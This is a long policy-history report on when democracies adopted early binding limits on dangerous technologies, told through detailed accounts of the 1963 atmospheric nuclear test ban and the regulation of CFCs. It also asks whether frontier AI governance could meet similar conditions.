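# When Democracies Acted Early Against Catastrophic Technology Risks, and Whether Frontier AI Meets the Same Conditions

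## Early action and the conditions said to produce it

Democratic governments have sometimes put binding limits on a dangerous technology before the worst harms experts feared had occurred. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. During the 1970s American officials set safety rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy the ozone layer. Several democracies that could have built nuclear weapons, including Sweden, chose not to.

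These episodes now interest people who work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them. If governments restrained bombs and chemicals in time, perhaps they can do the same with AI. Whether the precedents support that hope depends on how early those governments actually acted and what made it possible.

### Three dates

Early action is binding restraint adopted before the main harm occurs, even if smaller harms have already occurred. Whether a case fits this definition depends on three dates: the first credible warning, the first binding rule and the first large harm. A warning is credible once qualified people explain how the harm would occur. A rule is binding if it obliges someone, so a voluntary pause does not count. The obligation can come from a statute, a treaty, a condition on funding or a leader's order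 to his own agencies.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | First large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1954, after fallout from an American test in the Pacific | 1963 | 1954 for local injuries; worldwide fallout built up over years |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (American aerosols); 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | Ozone hole reported in 1985 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976 | None known |
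| Biological weapons | 1925, when states agreed to ban their use in war | 1969 (United States); 1972 (treaty) | Japanese attacks in China in the 1940s; none from American weapons |
| National nuclear weapons programmes | 1945 | 1968 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | None: no later nuclear state has used a bomb |

Recombinant DNA is the clearest example of early action among the five cases. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and official US guidelines followed in July 1976, before anyone had been harmed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the biochemist Paul Berg, who wrote in 2008 that 33 years of experiments had produced no hazard to public health. The rules may explain that record, or the experiments may have posed little danger to begin with.

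The test ban, by contrast, came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion, when fallout had already injured people. It counts as early only if the main harm was the fallout that further decades of testing would have added.

CFCs fall between the two, and sources disagree about whether governments acted early. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) treats the ozone layer as a case of acting too late, with thousands of extra skin cancers to come over the following fifty years. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* describes the Montreal Protocol as action taken "at an early stage before its effects were felt". The dates do not settle the question. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the first warning to 1974, the American aerosol ban to 1978 and the Antarctic measurements to 1985, so the first binding rule came before the discovery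 of the ozone hole and the treaty came after it. Montreal still qualifies as early action under the definition above, because most of the damage that unchecked emissions would have done lay ahead in 1987. But the size of that damage is an estimate, as it is in every case where restraint prevented the main harm.

Another definition, from the research group AI Impacts, avoids some of this by counting years. AI Impacts was looking for precedents for work on AI risk, and it calls action early if it begins at least fifteen years before the predicted event. One of its better examples is the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret from 1936. The bomb arrived only eleven years after the patent, in 1945, though Szilárd may well have expected it later. This definition requires a longer lead time but accepts much weaker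 action, since a secret patent restrains hardly anybody. It also requires a predicted date, which many warnings lack. The first binding rule is a more useful marker for studying what governments did.

### The usual list of conditions

In a typical short explanation, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and economic arrangements that dealt with who would pay. Political scientists add the attitude of the regulated firms and the effect of sudden shocks. Together, these explanations give four conditions: a low cost of restraint, industry acceptance, expert agreement and a focusing event.

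Limiting a technology means giving up some of what a state, firm or laboratory would gain by carrying on. This matters in a democracy because politicians face the loss before the next election, while the benefit may arrive decades later. In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) studied when elected governments accept such trade-offs. The hurdles he identified include electoral risk, which arises because voters have limited attention, and the difficulty of predicting distant effects in a complex world. *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-term Policymaking* (2021), a preprint on climate policy in rich democracies, argues that proportional representation reduces electoral risk by making politicians' seats safer, which leaves them freer to impose short-term losses.

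A substitute directly reduces the losses from a restriction by providing most of the benefit of the restricted activity. It might be a different chemical, a safer procedure or an ally's protection. Fewer voters then lose anything, and fewer employers complain to their representatives. Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, argued that substitutes for CFCs did more to make a treaty possible than public opinion did. He also quoted the political scientist Karen Litfin, who saw a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which industry would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people thought regulation impossible without at least the promise of substitutes. A substitute that reached the market after a rule may therefore be a result of the rule, in which case it cannot help explain why the rule was adopted.

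Industry acceptance means that the few firms that dominate the regulated activity support binding rules or stop opposing them. These firms have money for lobbying, employees in many constituencies and technical knowledge that legislators lack. When they stop objecting, a bill or treaty loses its best-informed opponents. Governments can sometimes buy this acceptance. The 2021 preprint found that standing negotiation between industry and the state plays a role, because it lets governments compensate those who lose out and so defuse organised opposition.

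Expert agreement works through advice. The standard account comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on what he called epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share a causal account of a problem and a policy for it, and who have access to decision-makers. In Haas's full definition the members share four things:

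- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy project.

The causal explanation starts with officials who do not know where their country's interest lies, as when they face a threat to the ozone layer or an untried nuclear strategy. They consult specialists, delegate work to them and gradually adopt their view of the problem. Some of the specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence lasts longer. The experts must agree on enough to recommend the same thing, but they do not need to be certain about the science. Pielke argued that scientific uncertainty did not block action on ozone.

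It is unclear how much this theory explains. Haas conceded that the distribution of power among states strongly limits what experts achieve, and he concluded from John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning that experts could agree only away from "the political whirl". Two decades later Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Such research can show how experts mattered in one episode, but it is much weaker evidence of how often experts agreed and still failed to get the policy they wanted.

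The last condition usually listed is a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a known risk up the political agenda. The idea belongs to a theory that John Kingdon published in 1984. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it, problems, proposed policies and politics (including elections and the national mood) run as three independent streams. Change becomes possible when the three meet, and a disaster can bring them together by making a problem impossible to ignore.

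Kingdon's definition of a focusing event included powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, the political scientist who has done most to refine the concept, considered this too broad. His narrower definition covers events that are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or revealing of future harm. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same moment. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out this definition and applies it to COVID-19. Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will change anything. The word "potential" also avoids a circular argument, since if events counted as focusing only when policy changed, they would explain policy change by definition.

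Many shocks lead to no policy change. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings in the United States, which draw intense attention but seldom produce new law. Part of the reason is that shocks also mobilize interest groups. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that these groups often work to expand or contain an issue after a disaster.

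This condition fits awkwardly with early action because most focusing events are harms, so a government that waits for one may be waiting for the thing it ought to prevent. The useful focusing events are small accidents and alarming measurements. Even a measurement must reach the right audience. According to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a Japanese scientist reported extremely low Antarctic ozone at a specialist symposium in 1984, but its full significance became clear only after British data appeared in 1985.

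### Security framing and verification

The usual list comes largely from environmental policy, and it leaves out two things that matter more when the technology has military value.

Securitization is presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School developed the concept. In the theory, as E-International Relations explains it, the audience has to accept the claim before leaders can break normal rules. In a democracy that audience includes legislators and voters, and their acceptance can move a decision from open debate to the executive and the military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that the response may then escape legal and political control.

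Whether "security framing" leads to restraint depends on what leaders name as the threat. If they name the technology, exceptional measures can include giving it up. The same logic supports secrecy, emergency funding and a faster programme if the threat they name is a rival who might get the technology first. Security framing therefore favours restraint only when leaders can present restraint as making the country safer.

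Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that the others comply. Politically, it matters mostly when the agreement needs approval. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, and a senator's most natural objection to an arms agreement is that the other side will cheat. A government can answer that objection if it is able to detect cheating.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that verification will likely be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that verification matters a great deal for whether an agreement holds, though governments can sometimes sign without it. States adopted the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union then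 developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. Verification also has drawbacks. The United States later rejected one proposed method of checking compliance with the convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

### Judging whether a condition was present

Nearly all of these conditions are easy to find in hindsight. After a treaty succeeds, the substitutes look inevitable and the experts look united. A condition therefore counts as present only if evidence from before the decision shows that it already held and that the people deciding knew of it. For a failure, the decision date is the day a government considered restraint and declined it.

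| Condition | Present on the day of decision if |
|---|---|
| Low cost or substitute | Those who would have to stop had a workable alternative in use or credibly promised, or officials had judged the loss small |
| Industry acceptance | The dominant firms had publicly backed a binding rule or dropped their opposition to one; a voluntary pledge is not enough |
| Expert agreement | Recognised experts with access to officials shared one causal account and recommended one policy |
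| Focusing event | A sudden event had already reached the public and officials at about the same time |
| Security framing | Leaders had presented restraint as a gain in security, and those whose consent they needed had accepted it |
| Verification | The parties had, or the agreement gave them, a way to detect a serious breach |

Some entries will be "partly". Industry acceptance may not apply at all where the activity belongs to the state, as bomb testing did.

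Showing that a condition was present doesn't show how much it mattered. A working bulb is a necessary condition for a table lamp to give light, but it isn't enough if the lamp is unplugged. A working bulb, power and a closed switch are together sufficient. A switch within easy reach is merely helpful, because it makes someone more likely to turn the lamp on.

One clear success without a substitute would refute the claim that substitutes are necessary, and one failure with a substitute would refute the claim that they are sufficient. The claim that substitutes make early action more likely is the most plausible of the three, but it is also the hardest to test, because testing it requires many cases and a fair way of sampling them.

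The five cases of restraint are precedents that people already remember and that writers on AI governance often return to, so they are not such a sample. Those writers also study some failures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the unsuccessful American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. But a list made up only of successes cannot refute the claim that these conditions are sufficient for early action. This report therefore compares the five cases with three risks on which democracies had clear warnings and did not act in time.

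Leaded petrol shows that a substitute and a focusing event are not together sufficient for early action. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about the additive in 1922. Workers making it began to die in 1924, the deaths made lurid headlines, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. An equally effective alcohol additive existed, but the United States chose lead, and the phase-out did not begin until the 1970s.

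The companies behind the additive never accepted restraint, and an official study, paid for by General Motors, found no risk to the public. Alcohol was a substitute for motorists but not for the companies, because it was likely to be much less profitable for them.

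## The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it is still in force. The exception for underground tests did much to make agreement possible, because the weapons laboratories could keep testing and no inspectors were needed on Soviet soil.

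### How fallout became a public issue

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring them down. In the 1950s, the fallout that worried people most was strontium-90. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained to parents in St. Louis, Missouri, how it entered the body. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium and follows it through the food chain. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children drink the milk and store the strontium in their growing bones and teeth. About half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk. Families living thousands of miles from a test site could therefore still consume fallout in their food.

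The public learned about fallout through an accident. In late February 1954, an American bomb test in the Pacific called Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT), when its designers had expected 8. A military analysis published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) concluded that such a bomb contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life. Fallout from Bravo reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one man's death. Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

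The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling collected 2,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against testing, and campaigners founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Scientists still disagree about how low doses of radiation affect health. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively suggested that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. If so, the treaty came too late to prevent substantial harm.

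The St. Louis committee that published the booklet measured exposure in living children by collecting their baby teeth, which take up strontium as they form and fall out naturally. From December 1958, volunteers directed by Louise Reiss distributed collection forms through schools, libraries, drugstores and scout groups. They catalogued almost 15,000 teeth in the first year, according to the Becker Medical Library. The Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the final total at 320,000 teeth, about 100,000 of which the survey's researchers never used. The survey measured only exposure, and nobody at the time followed the children to see whether they fell ill.

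Medical Xpress (2009) reported the best-known result, that children born in 1964 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1950. This result cannot have influenced the treaty, which came into force before the children born in 1964 were alive. They would have started losing baby teeth around 1970. The laboratory opened only in 1961. Officials may have learned of earlier, smaller increases in time, and the collection drives taught many parents about strontium regardless of the measurements. But The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) goes well beyond this evidence when it claims that the study "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign.

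Women Strike for Peace was a more openly political campaign. Many of its founders belonged to SANE but thought its male leaders were too slow. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that an estimated 50,000 women in 60 American cities joined a one-day strike on 1 November 1961. The estimate came from the organisers, and the movement's own historian could not verify it. The women lobbied Congress, sent a delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva and campaigned under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison". In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communists, summoned fourteen of them. The women brought their children and handed roses to the witnesses, and the congressmen ended up looking worse than the women they had summoned.

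Opinion polls found support for both a test ban and testing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' 1997 release *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong* counted ten earlier surveys going back to 1957, and in all but a 1958 survey, between 61 and 85 per cent of Americans supported a ban. Yet in a July 1961 Gallup poll cited by the JFK Library, taken while the United States had paused its own tests, the public approved of testing by two to one. The two findings are compatible if many people wanted a ban that also bound the Soviet Union, but wanted American tests when they doubted that Moscow would keep its word. By the time the Senate considered the treaty, Gallup found 63 per cent in favour and 17 per cent against.

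### The moratorium and the deadlock over inspections

The three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower disliked the damage this did to his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

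In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would lead the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests, which made Washington look like the obstacle. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect cheating. They proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. The Soviet Union accepted, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no full-scale tests for almost three years (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns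 50*).

The moratorium was voluntary, and the negotiators never managed to turn it into a treaty covering every kind of test because underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. An explosion in the open air produces sound waves and radioactive debris that sensors can detect from far away, but an underground explosion produces mainly seismic waves, as an earthquake does. American officials wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor to find out whether a test had caused it.

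American tests in late 1958 seemed to show that this problem was worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. An Air Force office had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the mistake took years to come to light. Using the wrong figures, Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that detecting small tests reliably might mean inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year. Opponents of a ban also made much of a theory that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an enormous cavity. The theory survived scientific scrutiny, although a ten-kiloton test would have needed a hole of about a million cubic metres, and some advisers doubted that anyone could dig it.

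Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. The suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The two sides bargained over the number of inspections a year but never agreed on why any were needed. The figures below come from Burr and Montford.

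| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| May 1961 | As few as 12 | No constructive reply, in the State Department's view |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10; Kennedy had privately authorised 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Ready to accept a ban that needed none | None |

By early 1963, the minimum number of yearly inspections Kennedy would privately accept was two more than the maximum Khrushchev would allow. Burr and Montford doubt that a comprehensive ban failed because of this gap. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented an agreement anyway. By then, new American research had found fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had feared. Kennedy's advisers still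 thought inspections were necessary to deter cheating, while the Soviet Union took the same research as proof that inspections were unnecessary.

Meanwhile relations had worsened. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, just before a summit at which the leaders might have settled the remaining issues. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev broke the moratorium, and the United States resumed underground tests the same month. In October Soviet scientists exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. The United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which now included France, carried out a record 178 tests.

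The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. It was a focusing event, though it drew attention to the danger of war rather than fallout. Both leaders became keener on an agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections, and talks in January 1963 broke down over the same inspection numbers as before. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, continued to discuss the subject in private letters. On 10 June 1963, in a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks and promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

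### Twelve days in Moscow

In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. He had rejected similar American proposals in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

The American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, first met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. They still asked for a comprehensive ban, but he refused to allow even one inspection, and they settled on a limited ban. The details took until 25 July, and the JFK Library counts twelve days of negotiation. One difficult point was the right to withdraw. The White House needed it to satisfy the Senate and wanted it mainly in case China began testing. The negotiators agreed that a country could leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests.

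For the weapons laboratories, underground testing was a substitute in the sense used in the previous section. It cost more, but designers could still find out whether a new warhead worked. It was also clearly available before the treaty, whereas it is harder to show that substitutes for CFCs came before their regulation. The AEC had shown in 1957 that it could test a device deep underground, and in October 1961 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, planned to keep improving the technique in case atmospheric tests were banned. Underground testing was an imperfect substitute because very large bombs are difficult to test that way, and American military leaders thought the Soviet Union was ahead in those.

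The exemption for underground tests also dealt with verification, because those were the tests that nobody could reliably detect from abroad. Cheating would now require exploding a bomb in the open air, in space or under water. When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors had detected the first explosion almost immediately. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy in about July 1962 that under an atmospheric ban, the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

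So the same exemption satisfied both the people who wanted to keep testing and those who feared that the other side would cheat. This was partly luck, because the form of an activity that is hardest to monitor need not be the one its users most want to keep.

### The Senate and the price of military support

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could probably have stopped it by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that keeping American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments". On 12 August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

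- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- continued support for the weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it;
- better monitoring of nuclear activity abroad.

Carl Kaysen, who had been in the American delegation in Moscow, later called this a "high price". The third condition, known as Safeguard C, required the United States to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing by keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. That condition alone had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended it in 1993, and the United States had never resumed such tests.

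The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories played much the same role as dominant firms in a regulated industry. The administration won the Chiefs over by compensating them, largely with more underground nuclear testing, which many supporters of a ban had hoped to end.

Scientists disagreed about the treaty. The physicist Edward Teller, who had led the scientific work on the hydrogen bomb, was its most prominent opponent. He argued that it would give the Soviet Union an edge, and John Foster, head of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, shared his concerns. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's chief civilian scientist, and Norris Bradbury, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supported it. *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an account on the history blog Fascinating Politics based on a congressional almanac, describes these positions. Five years earlier,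 Teller had wanted a partial ban that left room for underground tests. The 1963 treaty gave him that exemption and he still opposed it, so allowing a substitute for a banned activity does not win over everyone who wants to continue it.

Experts therefore only partly agreed, but it mattered that the Chiefs were not among the dissenters. According to the same account, they persuaded Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, who had been sceptical, and his support influenced other conservatives. Eisenhower and Richard Nixon also publicly backed the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 votes to 1, though Time reported that several of those in favour had reserved the right to change their minds. Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, opposed it.

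Senators considered verification once more on 23 September, when they rejected, by 76 votes to 16, a proposal to delay the treaty until it provided for on-site inspections. The next day they approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed. Some accounts, including the JFK Library's, date this final vote to 23 September, but the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1963) lists it for 10:30 a.m. on the 24th, and the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133* has the same date.

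### Protest or superpower interest

Jerome Wiesner is the best witness for the view that protest produced the treaty, since as Kennedy's science adviser he was close enough to know. According to Robinson, he said the credit for persuading Kennedy belonged to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, "not to the arms controllers inside government". But Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956, and he and Macmillan publicly proposed a ban on atmospheric tests on 3 September 1961, two months before the women's first strike. The strikers may well have strengthened his resolve to pursue a ban he already supported.

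Protest also poorly explains the treaty's timing. It was intense in 1961 and 1962, when the two superpowers together tested more than 200 weapons. The Americans and British had offered a limited treaty in August 1962, but the Soviet position did not change until July 1963, and American protesters had no obvious influence over Khrushchev.

The declassified documents show what each government hoped to gain. Kennedy feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China, while the Soviet Union worried about West Germany. In a briefing for the Joint Chiefs on 30 July 1963, the CIA attributed Soviet interest in the treaty to the wish to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the quarrel with China, and a relaxation of tension in Europe that could allow cuts in military spending. The Americans also expected to keep their technical lead. McNamara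 assured the West German chancellor that the Soviet Union would never catch up with American nuclear technology under the treaty.

In this case, the security framing favoured restraint. Kennedy told the public that the treaty would strengthen American security, and the Joint Chiefs accepted that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages once they had their safeguards.

Yet officials in the same documents worry constantly about public opinion, above all abroad. In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and named Japan, Germany and Britain as allies the country might lose. In 1961 Kennedy hesitated to resume testing because of how the United Nations would react. In 1962 he worried that a test in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that somebody could photograph. Khrushchev, too, thought a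 three-environment ban met the demands of world opinion.

Concern about public reaction was one reason the United States rejected an early proposal for the kind of treaty it signed in 1963. In January 1959 the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, suggested banning atmospheric tests and leaving underground tests for later. Dulles refused, because giving up on a comprehensive ban would let the Soviet Union walk out and blame the United States.

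Governments wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but that does not fully explain why they settled for a partial ban. Macmillan had warned in 1959 that permitting any testing would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. Some of Kennedy's advisers also doubted that an atmospheric ban would hold such countries back, though they "believed it was worth a try". But the limited treaty could clearly reduce fallout, which was what had frightened people.

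The most likely explanation is that fear of fallout made atmospheric testing politically damaging and kept governments negotiating through five years of failure, while strategic interest and the chance to avoid inspections determined when they agreed and on what terms. The documents rule out protest as a sufficient cause, but they do not establish whether the treaty would have happened without protest.

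### What the treaty left undone

The treaty achieved its main purpose, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China regarded it as superpower hypocrisy and never signed. France held 50 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, contrary to Kennedy's main hope for the treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Some underground tests also leaked radiation, and Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* describes a Soviet site in what is now Kazakhstan as having the worst leaks.

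The arms race continued for three more decades, with tests held underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The first of the Chiefs' safeguards had committed the United States to an active testing programme, so some of this testing followed directly from the bargain that got the treaty through the Senate. The United States was still testing in Nevada in 1992, when the Senate voted for a nine-month halt.

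Kennedy had called the treaty a first step, but the public pressure that might have produced a second one faded. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty itself caused this, because it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race and people then cared less about the rest. The historian Paul Boyer traced the same decline in *From Activism to Apathy*, his study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons after 1963. The loss of public pressure can only partly explain the lack of a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev had refused inspections when the pressure was strongest, and senior Soviet officials did not accept the openness that inspections required until years later.

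Governments agreed on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 33 years after the limited one, but it has never come into force. By 1996 monitoring had improved so much that experts could detect underground tests above one kiloton with high probability. Opponents in the United States still said that nobody could verify the treaty, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999.

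## Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1992

Like the test ban, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 began modestly, requiring industrial countries only to halve production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. But within three years governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Private companies made CFCs, so the positions of a few firms mattered a great deal. DuPont, the largest producer, helped to defeat American regulation in 1980 but supported an international limit in 1986.

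### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began selling them in 1928 as refrigerator coolants to replace poisonous or flammable ones. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and unusually stable, and companies soon used them to propel sprays, make foam, cool cars and clean circuit boards.

CFCs turned out to be harmful because they were so stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, proposed that the molecules drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off a molecule of ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then loses its oxygen to a loose oxygen atom, which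 frees the chlorine to react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts and more damage to crops.

### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

All this was a hypothesis in 1974, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland still held a press conference and called for a boycott of CFC sprays, such as deodorant and hairspray, and a ban on them. They warned that even a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements disputing the science. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that a trade magazine suggested the two chemists were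 Soviet agents.

Politicians and companies still moved quickly. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. That June Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Competitors followed and advertised the change. Almost every American company had switched by the time three federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada and Sweden also introduced bans. Germany unsuccessfully sought a ban across the European Community.

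The companies that filled aerosol cans could switch easily because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed and other propellants were cheaper than CFCs. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calls the national bans "zero-cost" and says they needed hardly any research. That is true for these companies, but the costs to DuPont were substantial. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the boycott put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, and spare capacity kept their prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

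The United States adopted this rule against the wishes of DuPont, its dominant CFC producer, which counts against the idea that industry acceptance is a necessary condition. However, the firms that would have to obey the ban were the can fillers, and they had already accepted the change. They had alternatives to CFCs, so DuPont could not keep them as customers.

### The stalled limit, 1980 to 1985

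In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing the remaining uses of CFCs, mainly in refrigeration, foam and cleaning, and eventually banning them. The National Academy of Sciences had recently predicted that ozone would fall by 16 per cent. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and buyers of CFCs, and industry blocked the proposal.

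These uses had no cheap substitute. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for one in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and around 1981 they abandoned the research. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while customers could still buy CFCs. In 1983 two economists estimated that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would push prices up by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

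Three other developments made regulation less likely. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was hostile to regulation in general. The public lost interest once CFC sprays had disappeared from the shops.

We cannot tell from this episode exactly which missing condition was decisive, because so much differed from 1978. But the EPA made its proposal before Reagan took office, while the official forecast was still alarming, and it met organised opposition from the start. A serious expert warning and a willing agency were therefore not enough. The lack of a substitute probably mattered both because it made restraint more expensive and because it kept the users of CFCs on the producers' side, since a refrigerator manufacturer could not give up CFCs as Johnson Wax had.

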